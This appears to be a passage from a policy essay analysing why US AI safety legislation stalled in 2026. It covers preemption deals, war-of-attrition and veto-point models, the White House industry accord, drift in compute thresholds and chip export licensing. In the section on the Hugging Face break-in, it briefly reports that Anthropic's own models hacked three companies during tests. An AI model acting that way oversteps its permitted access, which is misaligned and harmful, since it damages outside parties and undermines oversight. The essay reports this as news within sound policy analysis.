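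Critics on the other side thought the draft covered too much. *Anthropic перепишет часть законопроекта об ИИ после критики со стороны специалистов* (2026), a Russian-language news report, says David Sacks warned that the draft's lower threshold for frontier systems could cover much of Silicon Valley and hurt start-ups.

### Devices that make promises last

An expiry date limits the loss from a broken promise. Suppose the values in the example are spread evenly over ten years, so that state laws are worth 1.2 a year and federal duties 2 a year. Suppose also that a government that guts the duties does so after the first year.

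| | No expiry date | Both halves expire after three years |
|---|---|---|
| Advocates refuse the deal | 12 | 12 |
| The deal holds | 20 | 14.4 |
| A later government guts the duties | 2 | 10.4 |
| Highest p that advocates accept | 0.44 | 0.60 |

With an expiry date, advocates lose 1.6 instead of 10 if the deal is broken, but they gain only 2.4 instead of 8 if it succeeds, unless Congress renews it. AI can change a lot in three years, and if Bullock is right that the most useful state laws would come in those years, advocates would lose more than the average value used here.

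The need to renew a law also creates uncertainty, because whoever prefers that it lapse, whether states or developers, can demand concessions for agreeing to renew it. The June draft included an extension of a 2015 law on sharing information about cyberattacks, because that law's protections were due to lapse.

Floor preemption protects advocates more completely. If a later government severely weakens the federal duties, state laws worth 12 remain, so advocates can accept the deal at any value of p. Developers, however, no longer get what they wanted from the deal. Someone would also have to decide which law is more protective. If a state required audits three times a year but set lower fines than Congress, the answer would be unclear, and courts might take years to settle it.

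An independent agency could make enforcement less dependent on one administration, because agencies run by commissioners with fixed, overlapping terms should change direction more slowly. Both House bills would instead have the commerce secretary appoint the main regulator, so a secretary who opposed the rules could choose someone who also opposed them. The FRONTIER Act would also let this regulator raise the coverage thresholds, which could remove some developers from federal oversight without restoring the state laws.

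Independence has become less secure, though, since Trump dismissed members of several independent agencies in 2025. The formally independent Federal Trade Commission voted 2 to 0 in July 2026 to seek comment on a statement arguing that federal law already overrides laws like Colorado's. Having state attorneys general enforce the same duties may be a stronger protection, because no president can dismiss them. But they could do little if the federal regulator never licensed any auditors.

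Developers need protection too, and the FRONTIER Act would give them some. Its emergency orders would expire after 45 or 90 days, the government would have to justify them at a hearing, and a developer could appeal to a federal court. Federal officials could restrict a model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk only through these orders. This should make another surprise order less likely, although an official might cite a different ground, and a later Congress could remove the limits.

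The remaining device is to make preemption wait until the duties are working. State laws could stay in force until the regulator has finished its rules and licensed enough auditors to do the work. Suppose there is a 30% chance that this never happens and, if it does happen, a 25% chance that a later government guts the duties. If preemption starts at once, the deal is worth

0.7 × 0.75 × 20 = 10.5

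to advocates, who refuse it because state laws are worth 12. If preemption waits, they keep the state laws in the 30% of cases where the federal system never starts. The deal is then worth 10.5 + 0.3 × 12 = 14.1, and they accept.

This would answer ARI's complaint about timing. Developers would have to follow both sets of rules for a while, and they might worry that a hostile regulator would never declare the system ready. A fixed list of conditions, with a court deciding whether the regulator has met them, would reduce that worry. The FRONTIER Act already sets 180-day deadlines for its main rules, so its sponsors could have preemption begin when those rules are complete instead of at enactment. Of the four devices, this one seems to offer advocates the most while still giving the industry a national standard. It does not protect advocates against a government that later guts the duties,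 so it would work best with an expiry date.

### Whether the dispute is only about price

The preemption dispute between safety advocates and industry may be mainly about how much federal oversight would be a fair trade for the state laws, rather than about fear of broken promises. If so, opponents of a bill can be expected to support it when it adds federal oversight or preempts less state law. If they do fear a broken promise, they would also respond to changes in expiry dates, enforcement and timing, even when the duties and the scope of preemption stay the same.

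Several episodes support the view that opponents objected mainly to how much state law preemption would displace. Blackburn led the removal of the moratorium in 2025, but the following March she proposed her own bill, which preempted only conflicting state laws and included protections for children and creators (Mondaq's *Congress Takes Aim At AI*). She evidently did not object to all preemption. Bullock predicted that most safety advocates would support or at least tolerate the June draft if it clearly replaced only the existing frontier laws and others like them. Public Knowledge then switched sides when the FRONTIER Act narrowed the clause, even though the bill had also dropped the three-year limit. A group worried mainly about broken promises would have cared more about losing that limit.

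That last piece of evidence is ambiguous, because narrower preemption also reduces the damage from a broken promise. If advocates give up state laws worth 6 instead of 12, they can accept the deal with p as high as 0.7. People will also give up less for a promise they doubt, so the two explanations often predict the same behaviour. In the Argentine experiment, half of the rulers turned down a guaranteed payment, often because it was too small, which shows that even an enforceable promise can be rejected for offering too little.

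Some opponents fit neither explanation. The AFL-CIO rejected limits on state authority over AI in general, and Bores called preemption of future laws undemocratic. A better or more credible offer might not change their positions.

Congress and the White House had offered safety advocates almost nothing, which explains the failures up to March 2026 well enough. The commitment problem became relevant in June, when a bill first included substantial duties. ARI's objections to timing and permanence, and Bullock's doubts about the Commerce Department, are about whether those duties would ever take effect. Anthropic's insistence on a judge reflects the same distrust from the other side. A bill that kept the July version's duties and narrow preemption, but delayed the preemption until licensed auditors were at work, would be a fairly good test of these explanations. If ARI and similar groups still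 refused it, the likelier reason would be that the bill offered them too little or that they opposed preemption on principle.

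## Delay, vetoes and rules that go out of date

Two sides that trust each other to keep a deal may still put off making one, because each hopes the other will give way first. Congress can also fail to act because a few members can block a bill that most of their colleagues support, or because companies' voluntary promises make a law seem less urgent. Any of these three explanations could account for September 2026, when several AI safety bills came up in the Senate and none passed.

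### Waiting for the other side to give way

After the First World War, France had a large budget deficit, and its politicians agreed that the deficit had to end. In 1922 the finance minister proposed raising income tax by 20% across the board. Conservatives preferred indirect taxes, which fall mostly on the poor, and Socialists preferred a levy on capital. Neither would support the minister's plan, and for eighteen months the government did nothing while inflation rose sharply. *Why Are Stabilizations Delayed?* (Alesina and Drazen, 1991) uses cases like this to explain why countries postpone reforms they know they will have to make.

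They describe the delay as a war of attrition, a term that biologists use for two animals fighting over a prize until one gives up. Both sides want the reform and both lose by waiting, but the side that concedes bears most of the cost. Each side concedes when

cost of waiting one more period = chance that the rival concedes in that period × gain from outlasting it

Suppose safety advocates and developers both want a federal testing law, but developers want it to override state laws and advocates want it to leave them alone. Each side values its preferred version at 30 and the other version at 10, and loses 1 for each month without a law. Outlasting the other side is therefore worth 20 more than conceding, so each side waits as long as it thinks the chance that the other will concede that month is above 5%.

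| Situation | Gain from outlasting the rival | Monthly cost of waiting | Wait if the rival's monthly chance of conceding is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 20 | 1 | 5% |
| A crisis makes waiting more painful | 20 | 4 | 20% |
| The two versions are further apart | 40 | 1 | 2.5% |
| Stopgap measures make waiting easier | 20 | 0.4 | 2% |

In the starting case, if the contest lasts a year, the winner ends up with 18 and the loser with −2. Together they have 16, but they could have had 40 on the first day.

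In the original model, the government covers a fraction γ of its spending with wasteful taxes, such as inflation, until the two groups agree. The loser then pays a share α of the new taxes, which is more than half. A group concedes when

h × (2α − 1)/r = γ(θ + ½ − α)

where h is the rival's yearly chance of conceding, r is the interest rate, and θ measures how much the wasteful taxes hurt the group. With α = 0.75, r = 0.05 and γ = 0.5, a group with θ = 1.25 gives up when h falls to 5%, while a group with θ = 0.65 holds out until h falls to 2%. A group whose θ is below α − ½ never gives up, because the deadlock hurts it less than losing would.

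Delay also requires that neither side knows how much waiting hurts the other. If both knew, the side that suffers more would concede immediately, since it would lose the contest anyway. When the shares are equal, there is no delay, because neither side gains by outlasting the other. Anything that makes the deadlock easier to live with prolongs it. Alesina and Drazen give the example of indexation, which makes inflation less painful by adjusting payments for it.

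A coming election is another reason to wait. If advocates see a 60% chance that a vote in two months will let them write the law, they lose 2 by waiting and gain 12 on average.

In *Who Adjusts and When?*, Alesina, Ardagna and Trebbi (2006) tested the theory on a large sample of countries. Governments were more likely to end large deficits or high inflation during a crisis, when they had just taken office, when one party had a large majority, and when the executive faced fewer constraints. These findings support conflicting predictions about American AI law in 2027, when Democrats will have newly won both chambers but a Republican president will still be able to veto their bills. The findings also come from public finance, where the harm from delay shows up in prices every month, while the harm from leaving AI models untested is much harder to see.

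### Stages at which a bill can fail

A veto point is a stage in lawmaking at which one person or body can stop a proposal. In *Health Politics* (1992), the political scientist Ellen Immergut used veto points to explain why Sweden, France and Switzerland adopted very different health insurance systems, although doctors in all three resisted government control. Doctors did best in Switzerland, where opponents of a law could force a referendum on it. In *Veto Players* (2002), George Tsebelis argued more generally that change becomes harder as more people have to agree to it and as their aims diverge.

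A bill in Congress normally has to pass a committee and a floor vote in each chamber. The two chambers must then agree on one text, and the president must sign it. If a bill had a 70% chance at each of these six steps, it would become law about 12% of the time. In practice the steps are linked, because a president can help a bill through several of them or discourage congressional leaders from spending time on it at all.

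The Senate can skip most of these steps by unanimous consent, but any one senator can block this shortcut by objecting. An objection shows what one senator thinks but little about the views of the other 99. The majority leader can still schedule an ordinary vote on the bill.

Veto points can prolong a war of attrition because a side that can block its rival's version can hold out longer. Alesina and Drazen therefore expect reform sooner in countries where opponents find it harder to block.

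### Voluntary rules that forestall a law

Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett (2000) explain in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* why an industry may restrain itself before any law requires it to. Organising and lobbying for a law is expensive, so people will do it only if the law would add enough to what they already have. Companies can therefore prevent the campaign by voluntarily doing part of what the law would require.

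Suppose a testing law is worth 10 to the public and a campaign for it costs 5. The public will campaign and gain 5 overall. If developers first make voluntary promises worth 6, the law would add only 4, so the campaign is no longer worthwhile. The public gets 6 instead of 5, and developers avoid the law. Promises worth only 2 should not prevent the campaign, because the law would still add 8.

In this example the voluntary promises help everyone, but only if developers keep them. If developers drop them two years later, the public has to organise again, perhaps when fewer people are paying attention.

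People may also settle for less than the theory predicts. *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* describes experiments with voters, activists and government officials. Fairly modest voluntary environmental programmes made all three groups less likely to seek strict laws, even the officials, who deal with companies for a living. The effect was stronger when every company in the industry joined. The effect on AI policy could be different.

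### What the Hugging Face break-in changed

Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on July 16, 2026, before it knew who was responsible, and OpenAI took responsibility on July 21. The same day, Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, introduced a Senate bill for testing frontier models before deployment. His staff had probably already written most of the bill, though its timing makes it look like a response. *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) also describes a letter from watchdog groups asking Congress to investigate, and Anthropic's admission that its own models had hacked three companies during tests.

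The break-in influenced some later proposals. On September 9, Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, cited it when they announced the Stop Rogue AI Act. Under the bill, a federal standards agency would write guidelines for tracking and controlling AI agents, according to WLRN.

Warner's proposals also became stricter. His July bill would have set up a voluntary system for reporting safety incidents, while his September bill made reporting compulsory. The break-in is a likely reason, although other companies' disclosures and the chief executives' call for a slower pace came between the two bills.

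But new bills and stricter drafts did not bring Congress much closer to passing anything. In mid-September, Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reported that no bill had a critical mass of support. John Barrasso, the Senate's second-ranking Republican, said he saw no solution ready for a vote.

### Three failures in the Senate

On September 16, John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, asked for unanimous consent to pass his AI Emergency Button Act. It would have required any advanced model sold in the United States to have a "kill switch" controlled by the company rather than the government. Rand Paul, a Kentucky Republican, objected, arguing that such an open-ended mandate could cover search engines and medical software. He asked whether doctors would need a kill switch for drug prescription analysis. Paul proposed a bipartisan committee to study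 the risks of superintelligent AI instead, but Kennedy refused because another study could delay action (A News).

This was an example of a veto point, with little sign of a war of attrition. Paul objected because he thought Congress did not understand the technology well enough and that the mandate was too broad, not because he was holding out for a version that would put more of the burden on someone else. A narrower definition might have partly fixed the mandate's breadth. Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Congress' AI safety window is closing* that Kennedy had chosen unanimous consent because he thought a wider AI bill would be impossible before the election.

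The theory fits the talks between Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, and Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, much better. They and the majority leader, John Thune, were negotiating a requirement that developers take reasonable precautions against harm. The proposal would have let the commerce secretary demand proof of those precautions and send government auditors to test models. According to Ya Libnan's *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026), they were also discussing what role federal courts might play in blocking a release, and whether to override some state laws.

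*Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported on September 10 that senators might introduce a bill the following week. By September 29 the talks had stalled. A frustrated Cruz said that there was no bipartisan agreement and that his committee could take up a bill only after the election (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*).

Everyone in these talks wanted some law, but they disagreed about its terms, including preemption. Democrats also seemed ready to wait because they expected to win at least one chamber, according to WYSO's *Congress is under pressure to act on AI* (2026). They later won both chambers.

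Other evidence fits less well. Hakeem Jeffries, the House Democratic leader, was calling for immediate action, and Warner was trying to pass a bill. Republicans who expected to lose seats should also have been eager to settle while they could still get good terms. They may have counted on the president's veto to protect them after January, or been too divided to make an offer.

Trump said existing powers were enough, and House Speaker Mike Johnson said companies could slow down by themselves if they wanted to, so neither was really taking part in the contest. In the model, they resemble the group that never gives up because deadlock harms it so little.

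On September 29, Warner asked for unanimous consent to pass a bill that would create an AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department, with power to set enforceable standards. Developers would have to give the board access to new models at least 45 days before release, whereas access under the June executive order is shorter and voluntary. They would also have to report safety incidents within 30 days, or within 72 hours if an incident posed an imminent threat to national security.

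Cruz objected that the bill gave too much authority to the board and the Commerce Department, and said he would prefer a role for independent judges, according to Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026). He wanted any federal standard to deal with the "patchwork" of state laws, and he warned against legislating hastily. He also said he shared the safety concerns and was still working on his own bill.

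Most of these objections concern the terms, as one would expect from someone holding out for a different version. But Warner's bill did not yet have a number, and passing it without amendments was a lot to ask even of sympathetic colleagues. Warner may have expected an objection and wanted voters to see it before the election.

Veto points alone cannot explain why these bills failed, since other AI bills moved forward. Cruz's Senate Commerce Committee approved three bills on children's use of chatbots and AI toys by voice vote, according to its *Commerce Committee Advances Kids Online Safety Legislation*. Cruz wrote one of them with Brian Schatz, a Hawaii Democrat who also co-sponsored Warner's bill. Committee approval is only an early step, but it shows that the two parties could agree on AI when the dispute over terms was smaller.

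### The White House accord

Later on September 29, the White House released an accord signed by Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI (now part of SpaceX). Trump called it "morally binding". Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* quotes most of the text, which has four commitments.

| What each company promises | What the promise leaves open |
|---|---|
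| Monitor models during training and use, especially for cyber, biological and chemical dangers, and make sure they do not hack other systems | Which tests to use and how much risk is acceptable |
| Have an internal team check that these controls work | How independent the team is from management |
| Have an outside auditor or evaluator assess the same thing | Who approves the auditor and whether the public sees the findings |
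| Have an independent committee of the board receive the reports and see that the company fixes any problems | Whether the government hears about the problems |

The accord provides for neither a government-appointed auditor nor a single testing method (Business Standard, *US AI accord*). It gives officials no right to test a model before release and no power to block it. Auditors assess whether a company's controls work "as intended", so a company could pass with weak controls that work as it intended. Some signatories were already taking some of the steps in the accord, according to NPR's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026).

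Two months later, on December 3, the companies agreed to their first deadlines, Reuters reported. They would hire an auditor and form the internal team by the end of the month, and have minimum standards for their controls by January 31, 2027. Auditors may therefore start work before those standards exist.

### Whether the accord replaced a law

The order of events suggests that the accord did not cause the legislation to fail. Paul had blocked Kennedy's bill almost two weeks earlier. Everett and Gold published their report on the stalled talks before dawn on September 29, and Cruz objected to Warner's bill before the White House released the text. Some legislators may have held back because Johnson had announced on September 15 that he and Trump were summoning AI leaders to a meeting, but Trump and Johnson had already made their opposition clear.

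Senators who wanted binding rules kept asking for them. On the day of the signing, Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, published an article calling for mandatory testing before deployment. Two days later Warner said he would keep pushing his bill (Belmore (2026), in *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*). The MONITOR Act and the draft SAFE AI Act followed in December.

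The accord is more likely to have replaced a proposal within the administration. In July, Bloomberg reported that the White House was considering an independent body to vet AI models, based on the industry-funded regulator that oversees American stockbrokers. The accord has outside auditors but no such regulator. This is some evidence that it replaced the proposal, though the White House could still create the regulator.

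The accord could also delay legislation. When reporters asked Johnson about a law, he pointed to the industry's principles. The president's adviser David Sacks wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility", while Anthropic's Dario Amodei called the accord only "a start" (Basu 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). In the war of attrition, the accord would work like indexation, making the deadlock easier to tolerate. The environmental experiments suggest that it could also reduce public demand for legislation, particularly because most of the leading American developers signed.

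The accord says that "it may make sense to codify these steps" into law over time. In 2023, the White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* similarly promised that the Biden administration would pursue bipartisan legislation. Congress has still not passed a frontier safety law. That doesn't prove that the 2023 commitments prevented one, and they clearly did not stop California, New York and Illinois from legislating. A drop in support for mandatory testing among legislators who cite the accord would be better evidence that the accord is replacing a law.

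### Thalidomide and the crises that change nothing

A disaster abroad led Congress to tighten drug regulation in 1962. Estes Kefauver, a Democratic senator from Tennessee, had been investigating the drug industry since 1959, but a Senate committee had weakened his bill. In July 1962 the Washington Post reported how Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the Food and Drug Administration, had kept a sedative called thalidomide off the American market. Doctors in other countries had given it to pregnant women, and about 10,000 babies were born with severe defects. Congress strengthened the bill and passed it without a dissenting vote, and President Kennedy signed it that October.

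The new law required companies to prove that a drug was effective and barred them from selling it until the agency approved it. Previously, an application took effect unless the agency objected in time. The effectiveness requirement had little to do with thalidomide, which worked as a sedative but was unsafe. Kelsey had already blocked it under the old law. The disaster made it possible to pass a bill that Kefauver had largely written for other reasons.

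The political scientist John Kingdon described this pattern in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984). A crisis briefly draws attention to a problem, and a law follows only if somebody has a workable proposal ready and politicians want to adopt it. In 1962 there was one main bill, an agency to carry it out, and a supportive president whose party controlled Congress. In September 2026 there were several competing bills, no regulator for frontier AI, and a president who had just called the danger a hoax, partly for economic reasons.

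The harm was also very different, because photographs of disabled children needed no explanation, while the Hugging Face break-in hurt a company that few voters had heard of. In the war-of-attrition model, a crisis speeds up agreement only if it makes waiting more painful for the people who can concede, and the break-in did almost no harm to senators.

Even terrible and obvious harm may not be enough to get a law passed. In December 2012 a gunman killed 20 children and six adults at Sandy Hook Elementary School in Connecticut. Four months later, 54 senators voted for wider background checks on gun buyers, but the measure needed 60 votes and failed.

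Many AI researchers expect strict rules to become politically possible only after harmful incidents or near-misses, according to Mengesha's *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2026). Mengesha wants developers and governments to file plans in advance for what each would do in specified emergencies. These plans would help most in the few weeks when a crisis has everyone's attention, because less would be left to negotiate.

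### How a rule can weaken while its text stays the same

Conflict over a law continues after it passes. In *A Theory of Gradual Institutional Change* (2010), the political scientists James Mahoney and Kathleen Thelen describe four ways that rules change gradually.

- Displacement: new rules replace old ones, as when Colorado replaced its broad AI law in May 2026.
- Layering: lawmakers add new rules beside the old ones. A federal floor that left stricter state laws in force would be an example.
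- Conversion: officials use an existing rule for a new purpose. In June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to cut off foreigners' access to two Anthropic models.
- Drift: the rule stays the same, but circumstances change and so does its effect.

The federal minimum wage is a familiar case of drift. It has been $7.25 an hour since 2009, and inflation has since cut its value by roughly a third. Employers who wanted a lower minimum could get one without winning a vote, as long as Congress did not raise it.

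Mahoney and Thelen expect the type of change to depend on how easily a rule's defenders can veto changes and how much discretion people have in interpreting or enforcing the rule.

| | Little discretion | Much discretion |
|---|---|---|
| Strong veto powers | Layering | Drift |
| Weak veto powers | Displacement | Conversion |

### The 10^26 threshold

SB 1047 set a training-compute threshold of 10^26 operations, as do SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act. That was about ten times the compute used to train the leading models of mid-2024, so the threshold would have excluded existing models but covered the next generation.

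In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026), Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, reports that the company trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer operations than the 10^26 threshold, including some that advanced the frontier. He attributes most of the recent growth in capability to better algorithms, and says outsiders have usually overestimated how much compute the models needed.

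Suppose a law sets a threshold of 10^26 operations, and better methods cut the compute needed for a given capability to a third each year. A model that needed 10^26 operations when the law passed would need about 3.3 × 10^25 a year later and 1.1 × 10^25 after two years. A developer could then use almost nine times that much compute and still stay below the threshold. The leading models would remain above it if developers used the savings to train even larger models, but Kaplan's report suggests that Anthropic often did not use them that way.

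SB 53 still requires a developer with one model above the threshold to follow its safety framework. But the duties that apply to each frontier model, such as publishing a transparency report at release, could leave out the developer's other models. A rival with no model above the threshold would have no duties under the law, however capable its models were.

Some caution is warranted because Kaplan's figures cover one company, and he still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. The laws also count later modifications of a model, which he may have counted differently. But Anthropic has little to gain from revealing that a law doesn't cover many of its models, since legislators may respond by extending the law.

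The case fits the definition of drift but not the conditions for it in Mahoney and Thelen's table. A numerical threshold leaves officials almost no discretion, so by their account the rule should change through layering. It drifted anyway, because technology changed faster than the legislature acted. In California, only the legislature can change the threshold, and anyone who prefers the weaker rule just has to block the update. The July version of the FRONTIER Act would let officials raise its thresholds but not lower them, so they could add to the drift but not correct it.

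Legislators had a good reason to limit officials' discretion, since start-ups had feared an agency that could move the thresholds. But the certainty start-ups wanted also lets the rule go out of date. The European Union's AI Act is more flexible because it lets the Commission designate a model as posing systemic risk even if training used fewer than 10^25 operations.

A revenue test, by contrast, covers more companies as the industry grows, because more of them pass $500 million. Legislators could combine the two tests by lowering the compute threshold on a fixed schedule and exempting every company below a revenue limit that only legislators can change. Start-ups would know that they were exempt until they became large, and legislators wouldn't need to vote again each time training became more efficient. The schedule could still lower the threshold too quickly or too slowly, since nobody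 knows how fast training methods will improve, but keeping the threshold at 10^26 also means assuming that they won't improve at all.

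## Governments that depend on the industry

In the testing-law example, a neutral government has to arrange the payment. But real officials may depend on the industry's investment, or object to a law because it limits their own power. Either motive can lead them to block an efficient reform, even if no company asks them to.

### Influence without lobbying

In *Politics and Markets* (1977), the political scientist Charles Lindblom argued that business has a "privileged position" in market economies. Companies decide how much to invest, where to build and whom to hire. A government can forbid companies to do things but can't order them to invest, so it has to make investment attractive. Voters blame officials for unemployment and slow growth, so officials protect business to keep their own jobs, even when nobody lobbies them.

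Suppose the testing law's $100 billion benefit is spread evenly over ten years, while the developers' $55 billion loss comes from cancelled investment in the first two. When an official faces an election in two years, the country will have received only $20 billion of the benefit but taken the whole loss. Even that $20 billion is a reduction in expected harm, which voters can't observe. The official therefore has good reason to oppose a law that would leave the country $45 billion better off.

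Political scientists call this structural power. It favours the companies whose investment matters most, even if they never arrange a meeting or make a donation, whereas lobbying requires such action and favours companies with good access. A ban on donations would therefore weaken lobbying but leave structural power intact.

Taken too far, the theory implies that governments could never have passed pollution laws. Pepper Culpepper and Raphael Reinke refined it in 2014 by comparing how Britain and the United States rescued their banks in 2008. American officials got even reluctant large banks to accept government capital, because those banks could not do without the American market. HSBC could turn the British government down because it earned most of its money outside Britain. By the same reasoning, AI developers whose data centres, investors and main customers are American have less power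 over Washington than their size suggests, because although they can invest less, leaving would be very expensive.

*The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) lists company influence and society's dependence on AI among the ways governments could lose the ability to restrain AI. It rates company influence as reversible but dependence as difficult to reverse. These ratings are judgements rather than measurements, but they give a reason to think that oversight will become harder to introduce as more of the economy relies on AI.

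### Rulers who fear losing power

Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson described a different motive in *Economic Backwardness in Political Perspective* (2006). A reform can enlarge the economy and still weaken whoever is in power. The ruler blocks it if

added chance of losing power × value of holding power > ruler's share of the gain

They call those who stand to lose power "political losers". Compensating them in instalments would run into the commitment problem.

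The theory's most surprising prediction is about political competition. In a simplified version, a ruler with an advantage of m percentage points over rivals has a 50% − m chance of losing power, or zero if m is above 50. The reform halves the advantage. Holding power is worth 100 to the ruler, and the ruler's share of the gain from reform is worth 10.

| Ruler's position | Advantage (m) | Chance of losing power without reform | With reform | Expected loss | Decision |
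|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong competition | 10 | 40% | 45% | 5 | Accepts |
| Intermediate competition | 40 | 10% | 30% | 20 | Blocks |
| Almost no competition | 100 | 0% | 0% | 0 | Accepts |

Rulers who are neither strongly challenged nor entrenched have the most to fear, because a ruler with strong rivals has little advantage to protect and an entrenched ruler can safely lose some of it. Acemoglu and Robinson use the theory to explain why Russia's tsars held back railways and industry in the early nineteenth century. After Russia lost the Crimean War, foreign enemies were the more urgent threat, and the government began building railways.

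An AI licensing law could reduce a president's own power even though it would give the government more power over companies. The law would also set standards, deadlines and rights of appeal, which would constrain officials who now decide case by case.

### Growth and the stock market in 2026

American officials openly connect AI investment with light regulation. The White House's June executive order on frontier models, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, attributes growth and investment in AI to the administration's removal of "bureaucratic constraints". Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described the policy as setting guardrails and incentives and then letting "our private sector build", according to Free Press Journal's *US Set To Command 80% Of Global Computing Power By 2028*.

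On November 2, Bessent said that equipment investment had grown at an annualised 16.6% so far in 2026, the strongest first three quarters in sixteen years. Inside the Suits' *Said equipment investment hit a record, growing 16.6% a year* confirmed the figure and found that computers and other information-processing equipment accounted for 72% of the increase. Much of that equipment is imported, and imports are subtracted from GDP, so the boom adds less to growth than to investment. Still, an official who wants to announce record investment has a strong reason not to slow the companies responsible for most of the increase.

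The stock market gives officials another reason. Jensen Huang resigned as chief executive of Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, on November 12, and the company lost about $1 trillion in market value over the following days. President Trump and Vice President Vance pressed the board to take him back, which it did on November 23. Romm, Ember and Smith, in *Jensen Huang's return shows the lengths Trump will go*, report that Nvidia's shares rose more than 30% that day and the S&P 500 about 4.7%. When CNBC asked Trump whether the stock market had influenced him, he answered, "Probably so, but the bigger impact was the long term."

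This is close to what Lindblom described, with the president lobbying the company. But Trump had personal reasons to help. Huang had advised the White House and given money for Trump's ballroom, according to Business Standard's *Why Trump pushed to bring Jensen Huang back on top*. Trump's reported Nvidia holdings had grown from at most $1.3 million at the end of 2024 to between $12.5 million and $58 million a year later. The White House says outside managers run the portfolio and he cannot influence it. The episode is good evidence that Trump will go to great lengths to protect an AI company's share price, but it did not involve safety rules, so it is only indirect evidence about why he opposes oversight.

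The history of the June order looks more like ordinary lobbying. Trump was due to sign a broader version on May 21 but postponed it, reportedly after calls from David Sacks and technology executives (Mitchell 2026, *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*). However, Tech Policy Press notes that the May draft already ruled out mandatory licensing, although some officials had earlier talked of an "FDA for AI". The calls may have weakened the order, but they can't explain a clause that predates them. Structural power could explain it, and so could a sincere belief that licensing is a bad idea. Officials also cite rivalry with China at least as often as they cite growth.

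### Nvidia and the H200

Export controls on chips are the closest thing the United States has to compute licensing. The Bureau of Industry and Security, part of the Commerce Department, decides which foreign buyers can get advanced AI chips. In December 2025, after months of lobbying by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, Trump agreed to let the company sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers, with 25% of the revenue going to the US government.

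John Moolenaar, the Republican chair of the House's select committee on China, asked for the evidence behind the decision to sell Nvidia's H200 chips to China. Media reports had attributed the decision partly to progress at Huawei, Nvidia's Chinese competitor. According to Reuters' *US lawmaker demands details on Trump’s decision to sell Nvidia H200 chips*, Moolenaar replied that Huawei had obtained the chip in question illegally and would probably do worse with chips made in China. The administration argued that the H200 chips were generations behind the best ones.

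The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put the decision into effect in January. Officials had previously denied such license applications by default, and now they would judge each one separately. An exporter has to certify that American customers will not wait longer for chips and that its shipments to China will not exceed half of what it ships to American users. The buyer has to screen people who use the chips remotely, and an independent American laboratory has to check the chips' performance. The bureau issued the policy as a final rule without asking for public comment, which the export-control statute allows.

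In November 2026 Brian Mast, the Republican chair of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, released the licensing records. Nvidia and AMD had asked to ship 3.4 million chips, and by May 11 the bureau had approved 879,868. Critics emphasised that nearly a third of the approved chips were for companies on the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies.

| Buyer | Chips approved | On the Pentagon's list when approved? |
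|---|---|---|
| Tencent | 150,000 | Yes, since January 2025 |
| Alibaba | 75,000, of about 950,000 sought | No, listed in June 2026 |
| Baidu | 43,000 | No, listed in June 2026 |
| BYD | 4,000 | No, listed in June 2026 |
| Others | About 608,000 | – |

Of the approved chips, 17% were for a company that was on the list at the time. The 31% that critics cite includes chips for three companies added later. The timing is a weak defence of the approvals, because the Pentagon had briefly listed those three companies in February and then withdrawn the listing, so officials knew about the concern.

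A Commerce official told the committee in July that shipments of these chips to China had begun but were very few, according to Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China*. Nvidia booked $2.4 billion from H200 sales to China in the three months to October and has since stopped shipping the chips.

Those sales were only about 2.2% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue, so blocking them would have done little harm to American investment or growth. Structural power therefore explains the H200 decision poorly, unless officials expected sales to grow enormously. Lobbying explains it better. In January Nvidia's general counsel told the officials drafting the export terms that he had met Trump, who "wants this to go fast", according to Freedom Bunker's *Revealed* (2026).

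### Bills that would limit the president's choice

Congress has tried to take some of these decisions away from the White House. Mast's AI OVERWATCH Act would require the administration to notify lawmakers of chip exports to China and other adversaries, and would let Congress block those exports. Roll Call (2026) reported that his committee approved the bill 42 to 2 in January 2026, despite White House opposition. By then it also included a two-year ban on selling Nvidia's more advanced Blackwell chips to China. In March the committee approved the Chip Security Act, which aims to stop smuggling by making it possible to verify where exported chips are.

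These bills would reduce Nvidia's sales and take away a concession that the president can offer to China or to a company. According to Axios' *Bill to curb chip sales to China advances out of committee* (2026), Trump's supporters objected to the OVERWATCH Act because they thought it undermined his authority. The theory of political losers predicts this kind of objection. Republicans then controlled both chambers but faced a difficult election, which is roughly the intermediate level of competition at which the theory predicts the most resistance. However, one case can't confirm a prediction about levels of competition, and presidents of both parties tend to resist limits on their foreign policy no matter how secure they are.

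The scandal over Huang made the bills more likely to pass. Lau and colleagues report that Speaker Johnson and the Democratic leader, Hakeem Jeffries, supported adding chip restrictions to the annual defence bill. A revised OVERWATCH Act would permanently ban selling the most advanced chips to China or giving it remote access to them. Nvidia began requiring some overseas cloud providers to verify the location of their chips.

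### What chip licences suggest about compute licensing

Location checks could also help with domestic licensing, because a regulator that knows where the chips are can more easily notice an unlicensed training run. The main federal proposals would put frontier AI oversight in the Commerce Department, which already handles chip exports, but the record of its licensing office is less encouraging.

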